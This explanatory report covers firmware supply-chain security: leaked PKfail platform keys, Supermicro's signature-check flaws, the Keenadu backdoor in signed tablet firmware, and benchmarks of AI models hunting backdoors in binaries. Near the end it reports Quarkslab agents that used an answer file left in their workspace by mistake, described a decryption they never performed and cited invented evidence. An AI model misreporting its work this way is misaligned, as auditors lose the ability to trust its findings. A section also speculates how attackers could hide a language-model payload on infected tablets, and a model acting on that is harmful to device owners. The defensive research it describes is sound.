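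*CROSSCON* (2024) reports that connected devices without a secure update system are very common, and cites an analysis of 1,061,284 devices whose firmware was 19.2 months old on average. Old firmware can still pass secure boot, but an intruder can exploit its known flaws once the device is running. *Your Firmware Has Arrived* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces many flaws in the update process to verification steps that are incomplete or wrong.

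Researchers are still studying how developers put secure boot into connected devices. In *There's a snake in my secure boot!*, Baldrian asks developers to take part in a University of Bristol study on this. The study could explain why some leave it off, though developers who volunteer may be more interested in security than most.

An engineer can test a single product's chip directly by copying the firmware from a spare unit, changing one harmless byte (such as a letter in an error message), writing the file back to flash and switching the unit on. If the unit starts normally, the chip is not enforcing a signature check on that part of the firmware.

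## PKfail: when the keys or the checks themselves fail

A computer that checks signatures at every start can still run altered firmware if the wrong person has the key. In July 2024 the firmware security company Binarly disclosed that hundreds of computer models relied on a master key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". PC engineers call this master key the Platform Key, which gives Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) its name. The affected machines were mainly PCs and servers, but appliance makers also build on suppliers' firmware and could make the same mistake.

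### A test key in finished products

Most modern PCs start with a type of firmware called UEFI. Its version of secure boot keeps one list of signers whose start-up programs it accepts and another of programs it refuses. One key controls changes to both lists, and another, the Platform Key, controls who holds that key. The computer's maker should generate its own Platform Key and keep the private half secret.

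PC makers usually build their firmware on existing code, and many use code from American Megatrends International (AMI). That code came with a sample Platform Key for testing. Makers were supposed to replace the key before selling their PCs, but many didn't.

Binarly searched tens of thousands of firmware images from the previous decade and found a test key of this kind in more than 10% of them. Among images from the last four years, the share was 8%. It found 22 different test keys across almost 900 device models. The oldest affected image dated from May 2012 and the newest from June 2024.

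AMI shared these keys with its business partners, so they would have been a poor basis for security even if none had leaked. One test key did leak, when someone who apparently worked for a contract manufacturer published firmware source code on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The code included the private half of the key in an encrypted file with a four-character password that any password-cracking program could guess. According to Binarly, the code stayed public for at least four months in 2022, and it took five months for all the copies on the site to disappear. Seven makers, including Acer, Dell and Lenovo, used the leaked key in 364 products, among them gaming laptops and server motherboards.

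### Why altered firmware passes as genuine

Someone with the private half of the Platform Key can authorise adding themselves to the computer's list of accepted signers, without forging the maker's signature. The computer then checks their start-up program correctly, finds a valid signature, and runs the program. Secure boot is still switched on and reports no error.

CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) warns that such a program could survive reinstalling the operating system and that most security software can't inspect UEFI firmware. The program could be tiny. To keep a thin client on a PC, for instance, it would only have to reinstall the client whenever the owner removed it.

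Measured boot is more likely to reveal the change, because a PC's TPM also records which keys and lists secure boot uses. A company that knows the expected values could see that someone had added a signer.

### Twelve years with a warning label

Binarly's researchers found the problem without having to analyse any code. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that they were developing a new feature for their firmware scanner when they noticed the words "DO NOT TRUST" in the names of some devices' keys.

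Worried users had already asked about the label on internet forums, and a public vulnerability notice described the problem in 2016. The number of affected images fell between 2017 and 2020 but then rose again, and Binarly suspects that the industry forgot about the problem. In 2019 a service that distributes firmware updates to Linux users began searching for the label, but its search misses keys stored in compressed form. Nobody seems to have reported that the 2022 leak contained a private Platform Key until Binarly did two years later.

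The label had no effect because it was only text for people to read. As the CERT Coordination Center explains, UEFI firmware checks signatures against its stored keys and doesn't reject a key for being labeled untrustworthy.

AMI replied that it provides test keys for development, not production. That is true, but customers can easily forget to replace a test key because it also works in a finished product. Phoenix Technologies, a competitor, said that every independent firmware supplier had at some point had a customer who failed to replace the test keys. Supermicro said its latest firmware no longer had the problem. Intel said its affected products were out of support, so their owners will probably never get an update. Dell had the test key in at least one desktop model, although Binarly found that some other Dell products contained code to replace the key with Dell's own.

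Binarly also opened a free website where anyone could upload firmware for checking. In *PKfail Two Months Later*, Pagani (2024) reports that 791 of the first 10,095 images, or 7.8%, contained a test key. These 791 images came from medical devices, games consoles, cash machines and voting machines as well as ordinary PCs. Sixty-one of them had a 2011 test key from another supplier, Insyde. Binarly had previously seen that key only in old products. Some of those 61 images also contained a certificate from 2024, so a maker had recently updated the list of trusted signers without replacing the test key above it.

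The situation has improved for new products, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found no affected device released that year. For older computers, several makers have issued updates, and Microsoft and its partners released a tool that replaces the test key, but someone has to install the update or run the tool on each machine.

### A flaw in the checking code

Even if a maker keeps its key secret, its devices can accept altered firmware if the program that checks signatures has a bug. Supermicro, which makes server hardware, had this problem with its management controllers. A management controller is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard that lets staff control the server remotely, even when the server is switched off.

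Before installing an update, the controller checks Supermicro's signature on the new firmware. In January 2025 Supermicro fixed a flaw in this check that researchers at Nvidia had found. In *Broken Trust*, Ivanov (2025), a researcher at Binarly, explains that the controller used a table inside the uploaded file to decide which parts of the file the signature should cover. An attacker could change the table as well as the code, and the file would still pass. Ivanov got past the January fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products.

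One of those products had a separate root of trust that should have limited the damage, but it checked only the bootloader at start-up, so the controller still ran an altered kernel. A buyer who read "root of trust" in the specifications would probably have assumed it covered more.

Supermicro fixed these flaws too, and Binarly bypassed the new fixes. Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, judges that the third round of fixes, in January 2026, solved the problem, a year after the first round. His reservations are that Supermicro did not replace its signing keys and that, on one of the two boards he examined, the new check runs in a less protected part of the system, where an intruder with full control of the controller might be able to disable it.

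Supermicro lists more than 100 affected boards. It rates the last two flaws at 7.2 out of 10 for severity. It says that an attacker would first need high-level access to the controller and that it knows of no malicious use.

### Mistakes fixed in the chip

Supermicro could repair its checking code with an update, but a flaw in the start-up program built into a processor stays for the life of the chip. The best-known case is checkm8, a flaw in the start-up code of Apple's chips that a researcher, axi0mX, made public in 2019. It affected iPhones from the 4S to the X, and Apple could fix it only in later chips. An attacker has to connect a cable to the phone and repeat the attack after every restart.

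Fused keys cause a similar problem. Intel's Boot Guard, which checks a PC's firmware before UEFI Secure Boot begins, relies on a fused fingerprint of the maker's key, so the maker can't easily replace a leaked key. In April 2023 a ransomware group broke into the computer maker MSI and published 1.5 TB of its data, including four private Boot Guard keys that affected 116 MSI devices. According to Matrosov and Pagani, products with leaked Boot Guard keys were still getting new firmware in 2025.

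Some mistakes in a processor's checks can be corrected. Google's security team found that AMD processors verified updates to their internal instructions with an example key from a published American standard. Anyone could look up the key and use it to make an update that the processor would accept. AMD issued fixes for this mistake.

A maker can limit the damage from a leak by using different keys for different products. Matrosov and Pagani counted 154 Platform Keys in Lenovo's firmware from 2021 to 2024 and six in Acer's. Six keys are easier to guard, but a leak of one would affect far more computers. Using more keys seems safer when they are fused, because a leak is then permanent.

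### What happened when the 2011 certificates expired

Old keys can also be a problem. Since 2012, Windows PCs have come with Microsoft certificates from 2011, which contain the public keys that secure boot uses to check start-up software. These certificates expire, and Microsoft's *Refreshing the root of trust* (2026) describes replacing old ones as standard practice to keep ageing keys from becoming a weak point.

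Microsoft (2025) lists three certificates that expired in 2026. The one that approves changes to secure boot's lists expired on 24 June, the one for other companies' start-up programs on 27 June, and the one for Windows' own start-up program on 19 October.

On the first of these dates, Notebookcheck (2026) reported that PCs with the old certificates were starting normally. Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that they still were after the last date. UEFI firmware generally ignores expiry dates when it checks a signature. Otherwise, a computer with a flat clock battery might refuse to start. AMI's leaked test key expired in November 2021, but makers were still releasing firmware with it in June 2024.

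The expiry does weaken a PC's protection. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a PC without the 2023 replacements gets no new fixes for its start-up software and no additions to its list of refused programs. If researchers find a flaw in an old start-up program that Microsoft signed, an update can block that program on a PC with the new certificates, but a PC with only the old ones will keep accepting it. In 2025, for example, Binarly found a flaw in a signed program that let an attacker bypass secure boot on any PC that trusted the signer. A PC without the replacements would still report that secure boot was on, but the check would protect it less with each new flaw.

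Microsoft says that the vast majority of PCs get the new certificates automatically. Windows Latest's *Microsoft and OEMs couldn't fix all Secure Boot errors* (2026) describes problems that administrators raised at a question session held by Microsoft and PC makers in July. An administrator of more than 7,000 HP laptops said that forcing the new certificates onto test machines made them prompt for the recovery key to their encrypted disks. Another had about 700 HP laptops that accepted some of the new certificates but not the one used to approve changes. HP had also removed some older models from its list of supported devices because their firmware memory had no room for the new certificates. People with problems are the most likely to attend such a session, so these accounts don't show how common the failures were.

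The recovery-key prompts also make real tampering harder to spot. Windows' disk encryption can require the key when the TPM's record of the start-up process changes, as it should if an intruder alters the list of accepted signers. In April HP had released firmware that could corrupt the record, and some computers then required the key at every restart. Someone who has repeatedly entered the key because of a faulty update is unlikely to suspect an intruder the next time.

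Microsoft advises against turning off secure boot to avoid these problems, since that would remove the protection. It also warns that some PCs need new firmware from their makers, who may provide it only for models they still support. A television has the same weakness if its maker stops issuing updates after a few years, because the owner can't install new certificates on it.

### How much a passed check is still worth

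Most of these attacks require administrator access, to the PC itself for PKfail and to the management controller for Supermicro's flaws. An intruder who already has that access can use the flaws to stay in the machine and hide, but not to get in. A dishonest reseller can get access more easily, since anyone with physical possession of a computer can usually obtain administrator rights before the buyer sets it up.

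Finding Supermicro's flaws required specialists, but Binarly calls an attack with the leaked Platform Key "relatively straightforward", because it needs only standard tools. An AI-driven worm that had gained full control of an affected PC could probably carry out this attack.

Pagani counted that key in 230 of 10,095 firmware images uploaded to Binarly's website, or 2.3%, which is a rough estimate of the share of computers it exposed. Another 5.6% had test keys whose private halves are not known to be public, though AMI's partners may have had copies. The true shares could be lower, since people may have been more likely to upload firmware they suspected. On a PC without secure boot, the same attacker wouldn't need a key. On the roughly 92% of machines with no test key, the attacker would have to find another flaw or steal another key.

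An inspector should therefore find out whose key a device uses and how much of the start-up process the check covers, as well as whether the check passed. On a PC, the owner can do this in a few minutes by displaying the name of the Platform Key or uploading the firmware to Binarly's website. Television makers rarely offer anything comparable.

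## Keenadu: a backdoor shipped in correctly signed tablet firmware

Keenadu is a backdoor found in several brands of Android tablet. It was apparently in the firmware before the makers signed it, so it could pass as genuine without a leaked key or a faulty signature check. The security company Kaspersky made it public in February 2026 in *Divide and conquer*, a report on its research site, Securelist. The report's main example is Alldocube, a Chinese maker of inexpensive tablets. Every Alldocube firmware image that Kaspersky analysed had a valid signature, including the infected ones.

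### One extra call in a core library

Android apps share a core library of code that they all need to run. One function in it writes messages to the system's log. On the infected tablets, this function also called a second one, which unpacked and started the backdoor. Kaspersky found no other difference between the altered function and the genuine one.

Android starts each app from a parent process called Zygote, which uses the same library, so a copy of Keenadu ran inside every app. Android normally isolates apps so that a game, for example, can't read a banking app's data, but this didn't stop Keenadu because it was running inside both.

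Each copy received commands from a central part of the backdoor, which ran in the process that controls the whole system. The central part could download more code and run it inside any app the attackers chose. It could also obtain the tablet's location and give an app any permission, such as microphone access, without asking the owner.

Keenadu shut down if the tablet's language was Chinese and its clock was set to a Chinese time zone. It also stayed inactive on devices without Google's app store, which, according to Notebookcheck, doesn't work in China. An Alldocube engineer who tested a tablet with ordinary local settings would therefore have seen nothing unusual.

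### A server that waited two and a half months

To find out what Keenadu downloaded, Kaspersky's researchers sent its control server a request like one from an infected tablet. The server replied only with a time for the next contact, two and a half months later. The researchers worked out that each request included the date the backdoor first became active. When they changed this to a date far enough in the past, the server sent them its list of modules.

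This delay would have caused most product tests to miss the backdoor. A reviewer who recorded a new tablet's traffic for a month might have seen only one short exchange with an unfamiliar server. By the time the modules arrived, many buyers could no longer have returned the tablet.

The modules mostly made money from advertising. One recorded what people typed into Chrome's address bar and could redirect their searches to another search engine. Others secretly clicked on adverts, or claimed payment for app installations that no advert had caused. Another ran inside the Amazon, Shein and Temu shopping apps and could fetch further code. Kaspersky couldn't obtain that code, but owners had complained online that their tablets were adding items to shopping carts.

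The attackers also removed evidence. Soon after the Russian security company Dr. Web published an analysis of one advert-clicking module, the server began deleting that module from infected tablets. Anyone who examined a tablet after that might have found the backdoor but not the module.

### How owners and a public download helped

After finding an earlier backdoor, Triada, in the firmware of counterfeit Android phones in 2025, Kaspersky looked for similar cases. It found suspicious copies of the core library but did not yet know how they had got into the firmware.

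Some Alldocube owners had already noticed their tablets looking up strange server names and had posted about it online. Two of the names led to the same IP addresses as Keenadu's known servers. This suggested a connection, but unrelated services can share an IP address, so the researchers needed to examine the tablet's software.

They considered buying a tablet, but Alldocube publishes its firmware online. Using freely available tools, they unpacked the iPlay 50 mini Pro image dated 18 August 2023 and extracted the core library. The library contained Keenadu, whose hidden code included the two server names from the owners' complaints. Every later version for that model was also infected, including those released after Alldocube publicly acknowledged malware in one of its tablets.

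By contrast, the first firmware (7 November 2023) for a related model, the iPlay 50 mini Pro NFE, was clean. Every later version up to the latest one Kaspersky lists, from 20 May 2024, contained Keenadu. An auditor who examined this tablet at launch could have correctly reported that it had no backdoor. Owners who then installed official updates received it.

"NFE" stands for "Netflix Enabled". The tablet met a Google standard for high-quality streaming, which requires it to process protected video in an isolated part of the system to stop people copying films. Meeting that standard did not keep Keenadu out. Nobody has explained why the first version was clean. Someone may have kept it clean for the certification, or the programmers may have built it from a different copy of the source code.

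### What the valid signatures show

Kaspersky concludes that somebody very probably added Keenadu during the build, when the maker's tools turn source code into finished firmware. The valid signatures support this conclusion. Alldocube had previously admitted that someone had compromised its update channel, but an intruder who only replaced files on the update server could not have given them valid signatures without the private signing keys, which shouldn't be accessible from that server.

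This reasoning doesn't rule out an intruder who had also stolen the keys, and the PKfail case shows that private keys do leak. However, Kaspersky found a separate file containing Keenadu's code. According to the company's data, this file was in the firmware's source code, in a folder for components from the chip maker MediaTek. Its name made it look like a MediaTek component, but MediaTek has no such component. A thief who had only the signing keys could not have put a file there.

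Chip makers often supply components as compiled code, so a programmer who saw the disguised file would have had little reason to open it. The build tools then copied its contents into the core library, and the usual signing step gave the result a valid signature.

Kaspersky found the same backdoor in other makers' tablets, which also points to a compromised supplier more than to stolen keys. A thief would have needed each brand's keys, unless the brands shared them, while one supplier could have passed the file to all of them.

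Kaspersky has not named the firm where the file entered the source code, and it is unclear whether an outsider broke in or an employee added it. Dmitry Kalinin, a researcher at Kaspersky, thinks the tablet makers probably didn't know, because the malware imitated genuine system components. That seems plausible, although Alldocube kept releasing infected firmware after acknowledging a malware problem.

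The NFE tablet shows that a valid signature doesn't guarantee harmless firmware. Its first firmware was clean and its next version had a backdoor, yet both had valid signatures. Secure boot would have accepted either version, and so would remote attestation if the maker supplied the expected hashes. Somebody had to study the code to find out which version was harmless. A public log or a reproducible build might not have exposed Keenadu either, since the malicious file was already in the source code.

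Before running a downloaded module, Keenadu checked that the backdoor's developers had signed it. This check stopped rival criminals from taking over the tablets. Like the tablet firmware, the modules were harmful despite having valid signatures.

The signatures did show who was responsible for the firmware. They made it hard for Alldocube to deny that the infected images came from its own production process or from someone who held its keys, or to suggest instead that a reseller or somebody on the internet had altered the files.

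### How Alldocube and Google responded

Alldocube confirmed that four models were vulnerable, according to Notebookcheck's *Alldocube confirms critical security flaws in several tablets* (2026). It blamed security flaws in its supply chain but gave no details. It promised updates by 5 March 2026 and said that outside auditors would check the new firmware. Alldocube later sent several new versions to Kaspersky, which confirmed that they did not contain Keenadu. These versions help owners who install them, but the NFE tablet had clean firmware once before, so a clean version does not guarantee that later ones will be clean.

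In Android Authority's *Multiple brands of Android tablets shipped with built-in malware* (2026), a Google spokesperson said that Play Protect, the company's malware scanner for Android, automatically protects people from known versions of Keenadu and can disable apps that behave like it. Google also removed three infected apps from its store.

Play Protect can help with infected apps and downloaded modules, but the backdoor in the core library is harder to remove. The library is on a read-only system partition, and Android cannot start if it is deleted. The owner needs clean firmware from the maker, and Kaspersky advises people to stop using the tablet until they have it. *Malware can be hidden in a device* (2025), from Finland's national cyber security centre (NCSC-FI), recommends disconnecting infected devices that never get a fix and taking them to an electronic waste collection point.

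Google also told buyers to check that their device is certified. According to Android's description of the scheme, Google runs hundreds of tests, and certified devices must ship without preinstalled malware. The check is sensible, but a dishonest maker can get around the tests. Google's *Shutting the Door on the XCPE Botnet* (2026) describes a backdoor in more than 1.3 million television boxes. Google has high confidence that their maker, Videostrong, built it on purpose and sold criminals access to the boxes. *A hidden backdoor put 1.3 million set-top boxes to work for criminals* (Arntz, 2026) reports that the boxes were certified. Videostrong passed Google's tests by loading the malicious code only after a box's first startup.

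Google has since banned Videostrong from making certified devices and strengthened its firmware checks. It also helped take down the servers that controlled the boxes, but the backdoor is still in the boxes' firmware, and another criminal might find a way to use it.

### Comparing the device counts

Published counts for Keenadu range from about 500 to more than 220,000, because companies counted different things. Two other networks of hijacked Android devices, BADBOX 2.0 and Kimwolf, are much larger.

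| Malware | Count | Who gave it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keenadu | 13,715 users | Kaspersky, in Securelist | Users who had encountered Keenadu or one of its modules by February 2026 |
| Keenadu | Over 500 devices | Sophos' *Android devices ship with firmware-level malware* (2026) | Infected devices in Sophos' own monitoring on 4 March 2026 |
| Keenadu | Over 220,000 devices | Kaspersky, in Markovic (2026), *Preinstalled Keenadu malware turns up on 220,000+ Android devices* | First ten months of 2026 |
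| BADBOX 2.0 | Over 10 million devices | Google, in a 2025 lawsuit | Infected Android streaming devices |
| Kimwolf | Over 2 million devices | Krebs on Security (2026) | Infected devices, mostly unofficial TV boxes |

The Keenadu figures are compatible because they count different things. Kaspersky's first count covers people, including some whose tablets had clean firmware but who had installed an infected app. The smart-camera apps that Google removed, for example, had more than 300,000 downloads in total. The Sophos count covers only devices that its software monitors. Those devices included nearly 50 models from brands such as BLU, Doogee and Ulefone, but none from Alldocube. The malware on them was in the app that shows the home screen.

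Kaspersky's later figure is about 16 times its first. Markovic reports that the monthly number of devices found with any preinstalled malware grew more than 2.5 times in a year, so the spread of infections probably explains only part of the increase. Kaspersky also had more time to find infected devices, and it may have become better at recognising them.

CyberSec24's *BADBOX Malware Returns on Cheap Android Streaming Devices* (2026) reports that defenders cut more than 500,000 BADBOX 2.0 devices off from their control servers. That is far fewer than the ten million Google estimates for the whole network, because it counts only the devices affected by one countermeasure. Some BADBOX 2.0 devices were infected before sale, as the Keenadu tablets were, and others got the malware from apps that owners downloaded during set-up.

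Kimwolf mostly infects devices after the sale. According to Krebs on Security, its operators sent commands through services that rent out home internet connections to reach poorly protected TV boxes on the same home networks. They later shared a screenshot suggesting that they had also got into BADBOX 2.0's control panel, which would have let them install Kimwolf on its boxes. BADBOX has also installed a Keenadu module on some devices. Adding the three totals would therefore count some devices more than once.

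These networks are also hard to shut down. Bada (2026), in *Boîtiers Android TV*, reports that the authorities seized Kimwolf's servers in March 2026 and that an arrest followed in May, but a new version had been running since February. It finds its control servers through Ethereum, a public blockchain that no single company can take offline.

### If the payload were an AI model

Kaspersky describes no language model among Keenadu's modules, although the module that Dr. Web analysed used machine learning to interact with adverts. An attacker could have put a language model on these tablets by the same route. Keenadu could already fetch and load new code months after the sale, and its permissions would have let a model read messages, operate apps and install software.

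A language model would also have been useful to the attackers. Several of their advert-clicking modules worked on only one website each, so they had to write another for every new site. A model could probably have navigated an unfamiliar site or app without a module written for it.

The main difficulty would have been the model's size. A tablet with 8 GB of memory could run a model with about 7 billion parameters, which takes up roughly 4 GB. Sending it to 220,000 devices would mean transferring about 880,000 GB. Keenadu's operators stored their modules with a commercial provider, Alibaba Cloud, which would have charged for that traffic and might have noticed it. Owners might also have noticed the download, especially on mobile data, but Keenadu reported to its server whether a tablet was using Wi-Fi, so the operators could have sent the model only over Wi-Fi.

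The attackers could have avoided the download by putting the model in the signed firmware, but Alldocube's published file would then have grown by about 4 GB from one version to the next, which anyone could have seen without analysing code. A much smaller model would have been easier to disguise. On some devices, Kaspersky found Keenadu's loader inside a face-unlock app that already contained trained face-recognition models, so an examiner would have expected to find some weights there.

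Keenadu put a copy of itself in every app. It could not have done this with a 4 GB model, because ten open apps would have needed 40 GB of memory. The backdoor's central part could instead have run a single model and answered requests from the copies in the apps, but the model would still have taken up half the tablet's memory, and other apps would have kept closing or reloading.

The model would also have been slow, and running it for long would have heated the tablet and drained its battery. The infected face-unlock app was already set up to react when the screen turned off or charging began, so a hidden model could have run while the tablet charged overnight, when few owners would have noticed the heat.

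A thin client would have avoided nearly all of these problems. Keenadu already contacted a server and carried out its instructions, so the attackers could have connected a language model to the server and left the tablets' firmware unchanged. Owners would have seen much the same clues, such as odd domain name lookups and unexplained items in a shopping cart.

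## BinaryAudit: how hard it is to find hidden functions in compiled code and hardware

Kaspersky's researchers had unusually good leads when they found Keenadu, including owners' complaints and firmware that anyone could download. Someone auditing a new television usually has neither. In February 2026 the software company Quesma published BinaryAudit, a benchmark that tests whether AI models can find a backdoor in a compiled program without such leads.

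### Why compiled code is hard to read

Programmers give functions names such as "check_password" and write comments to explain them. A compiler drops the comments, and makers usually remove most of the names before release. The compiler also rearranges the code to make it run faster, which removes much of the original structure. For example, it may copy a short function into every place that uses it, or write out a loop as repeated instructions.

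An analyst can partly reverse compilation. A disassembler lists the processor's instructions in readable form, which is straightforward. A decompiler then tries to rebuild something like the source code, but the results are much rougher. *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) shows a small backdoor after decompilation. Its functions and variables have labels such as FUN_00130550 and bVar49, and one of the few familiar words left is "system", a standard function that runs a command. Many legitimate programs also use that function, so the analyst has to trace where the command comes from. Here, it came from a message that any device on the local network could send.

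Firmware adds further obstacles. A television's system image can contain hundreds of programs and libraries, and the maker may encrypt all of it. Radio chips and other components run their own closed code, often on a different type of processor. Even when a maker publishes its source code, an auditor needs a way to confirm that the firmware was built from that source, such as a reproducible build.

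### Half the backdoors at best

Grabowski and colleagues built the benchmark with Michał Kowalczyk, a reverse engineer known for finding malicious code in Polish trains. They chose four open-source network programs: the web server lighttpd, the load balancer Sozu, the remote-login program Dropbear, and dnsmasq, which assigns addresses to devices on a network. Many home routers contain Dropbear and dnsmasq. The team added backdoors by hand, then gave the compiled programs to AI agents, along with free analysis tools such as Ghidra.

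In most tasks, the agent had to say whether the program contained a backdoor and give the address of the function that contained it. In a few, it had to pick out the altered copies from a set of three. The team expected the comparison tasks to be easier, but they weren't.

Grabowski and colleagues did not try hard to hide the backdoors, and they think a skilled person could have spotted them fairly easily. Even so, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, solved only 49% of the detection tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 37%.

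Opus 4.5 took five minutes to find a backdoor in lighttpd that ran commands from an undocumented field in a web request. A search for suspicious words found nothing, so the model listed the outside functions that each library used. One library called a function that runs commands, and Opus 4.5 traced the call to a function named li_check_debug_header. The name helped, since the model called a "debug header" function that runs commands "a classic backdoor pattern". A more careful attacker would have removed the name or chosen a less revealing one.

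Opus 4.6 failed to identify a seven-line backdoor in dnsmasq. When a device joins a network, it sends dnsmasq a message with numbered options. The backdoor added a new option, number 224, and ran whatever command it contained. Opus 4.6 found the right function and recognized that it ran a command, but mistook it for a legitimate dnsmasq feature that runs scripts when it assigns an address. The model then moved on to other parts of the program without checking where the command came from.

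Quesma's *BinaryAudit/claude-opus-4.6*, a page of per-task results, suggests that this failure was partly bad luck. Opus 4.6 solved what appears to be the same task in two-thirds of its runs. On other versions of the dnsmasq backdoor, its success rate ranged from 0% to 100%.

An auditor could afford to check a router's programs with Opus 4.6 but couldn't rely on the answers. The model's 98 runs cost $420 in total, or about $4.30 each, and took 45 minutes on average. At that rate, checking 300 programs from a router would cost around $1,300, which is cheap for a security audit.

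### What a 28% false-alarm rate does to an audit

The agents also received clean programs, and 28% of the time they reported backdoors or other problems that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, reported that one server would run any command placed in its setting for how long to keep stored answers, but the source code only reads that setting as a number.

Backdoors are presumably rare, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem than 28% suggests. Let *p* be the share of firmware images that contain a backdoor, *d* the share of those that the AI flags, and *f* the share of clean images that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged images that really contain a backdoor is then

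*p* × *d* ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose an auditor scans 100,000 images and one in 1,000 is bad. With *d* at 49%, the AI catches 49 of the 100 bad images. The number of false alarms depends on *f*:

| False-alarm rate | Clean images flagged | Flagged images that are really bad |
|---|---|---|
| 28% (average in BinaryAudit) | 27,972 | 49 of 28,021, or 0.17% |
| 17% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 16,983 | 49 of 17,032, or 0.29% |
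| 0.001% (the most that Grabowski and colleagues would accept in practice) | 1 | 49 of 50, or 98% |

At a 28% false-positive rate, only about one flagged image in 570 is bad. A flagged image is only 1.75 times as likely to be bad as one picked at random. If a specialist needed a day to check each flagged image, the work would take more than a century, and 51 bad images would still have passed.

This example treats a whole firmware image as one program. If the AI checked ten clean programs separately and its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm 96% of the time. With hundreds of clean programs, as on a television, a false alarm would be almost certain.

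Opus 4.6 failed one of its clean Dropbear tasks in every run and passed five other clean tasks in every run, so at least some of its mistakes seem to depend on the program, and a second run would often repeat them. Repeating the test would help more if the mistakes were random, because two independent runs would then both flag a clean program only 8% of the time.

### What later models can do

Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* ranks 26 models, the newest of which are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from early 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 each detected 49% of the backdoors. GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, detected 46% and raised no false alarms.

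That last result is too little evidence to show that the base-rate problem is solved, because the benchmark has only eight clean tasks. If the model tried each three times, as Opus 4.6 seems to have done, it had 24 chances to raise a false alarm. A model that raises false alarms about 12% of the time would still have a 5% chance of raising none in 24 attempts. Showing that the rate is below 0.001% would take hundreds of thousands of clean programs.

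Between March 2025 and February 2026, the best score on the benchmark rose from 21% to 49%. But progress was uneven. GPT-5.4 scored only 18% at its highest reasoning setting. Quesma's ranking does not cover the much stronger models released since then, which probably find more of these backdoors.

One such model is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited group of partners in April 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that it can rebuild plausible source code from a compiled program that has been stripped of names. The team then gave it both the rebuilt source and the compiled program and asked it to look for flaws. The flaws it found included some in firmware that gave the researchers full control of smartphones.

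This suggests that Mythos Preview reads compiled code far better than the models in Quesma's ranking, but flaws and backdoors need different kinds of proof. Many of the flaws Mythos Preview found were memory-handling mistakes, which a tester can confirm by making the program crash. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that they lose this near-perfect check with logic errors, where the program runs smoothly but does something it shouldn't. The check also fails for a deliberate backdoor, which works exactly as written, so somebody has to decide whether the function belongs in the product.

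*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026) raises two more doubts. Anthropic did not publish the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output, so outsiders can't tell how typical its successes were. Language models also work best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and the post lists medical device firmware among the software that differs from it. A cheap appliance with an unusual chip would probably be harder for a model to analyze than a browser, though a television that runs Android might not be.

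*Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested where agents get stuck by giving nine models from the Claude and GPT-5 families 88 reverse-engineering puzzles and scoring eight stages of the work. On hard puzzles, the agents usually mapped the program's structure but then failed to understand what the important parts did. More time or reasoning effort rarely fixed this, and newer or more expensive models were not reliably better. Opus 4.6 failed similarly on dnsmasq, where it reached the right function but misunderstood it. Puzzles are easier than audits in one respect, because the agent knows there is something to find.

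Another approach is to run the program instead of reading it. BINSEC's *ROSA*, which does not use a language model, tries large numbers of inputs and looks for behaviour that suggests a backdoor. Running the program can be difficult, however, if it depends on a particular television's hardware.

### Encrypted and deliberately obscured programs

Security companies have also tested AI agents on code that manufacturers had tried to protect. In Bishop Fox's *Cracking Firmware with Claude*, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 decrypted a firmware image for a SonicWall network security product. A senior researcher at Bishop Fox had previously done the same work by hand.

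Bishop Fox acknowledges that the agent needed help. It received decrypted files from another version of the product, and the company says the task would have been impossible without them. The agent also kept repeating a method that wasn't working until the researchers suggested another, and it later needed a further hint. The researchers already knew that a solution existed. Encryption can therefore still stop an auditor who has only the downloaded file, but it is less reliable once somebody has decrypted a related version.

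Quarkslab, a security company that designs software protections, hid pieces of text in deliberately obscured programs and asked agents running Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 to recover the text. When the company chose its time limit, agents were taking about 45 minutes on average to recover text from protected code. They found ways around the protections and never undid them.

The agents' reports were less trustworthy than their answers, and sounded equally confident whether they were right or wrong. In one session, an agent found a file of answers that Quarkslab had left in its workspace by mistake, then described a decryption it had never carried out. In other sessions, agents mistook harmless anti-tampering code for spyware, sometimes citing invented evidence. Some commercial products contain similar protective code, such as code that stops people copying films, so an AI auditing a television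 could easily mistake it for a backdoor.

### Two hardware finds that people misread

Auditors can also find something real and misjudge what it means. The NanoKVM, which costs between €30 and €60, plugs into a computer and lets someone control that computer remotely. In *How I discovered a hidden microphone on a Chinese NanoKVM*, published on Telefoncek.si in February 2025, a Slovenian researcher described taking one apart and finding a 2 mm by 1 mm microphone that the official documentation did not clearly mention. Recording software was already installed, and early units had a preset password for remote login, so an intruder could have logged in and listened.

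The device also contacted servers in China, did not check that its updates were intact, and came with two tools that intruders often use to study networks. The researcher blamed extreme negligence and rushed development, and was "pretty sure" there was no malicious intent, though these findings could easily suggest a spying device.

Tom's Hardware covered the story that December in *February report from researcher found Chinese KVM had an unclearly documented microphone* (2025) and later added two corrections. The first clarified that the research was ten months old. The second gave a reply from the maker, Sipeed. It had built the NanoKVM around a general-purpose circuit board that comes with a microphone. Sipeed said the board's documentation listed the microphone, the NanoKVM's page linked to that documentation, and its product photos showed the part. Sipeed has since mentioned the microphone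 on the NanoKVM's own page and in its shop listing. It has also fixed several of the security problems, although Tom's Hardware could not confirm that it had fixed all of them.

Sipeed's explanation is convincing, because using an existing board is cheaper than designing a new one without a microphone. But a buyer who read only the product page would not have known about the microphone. The same explanation could apply to other suspicious parts. A light bulb with far more flash memory than it needs might contain a hidden model, or its maker might have bought a standard module in bulk.

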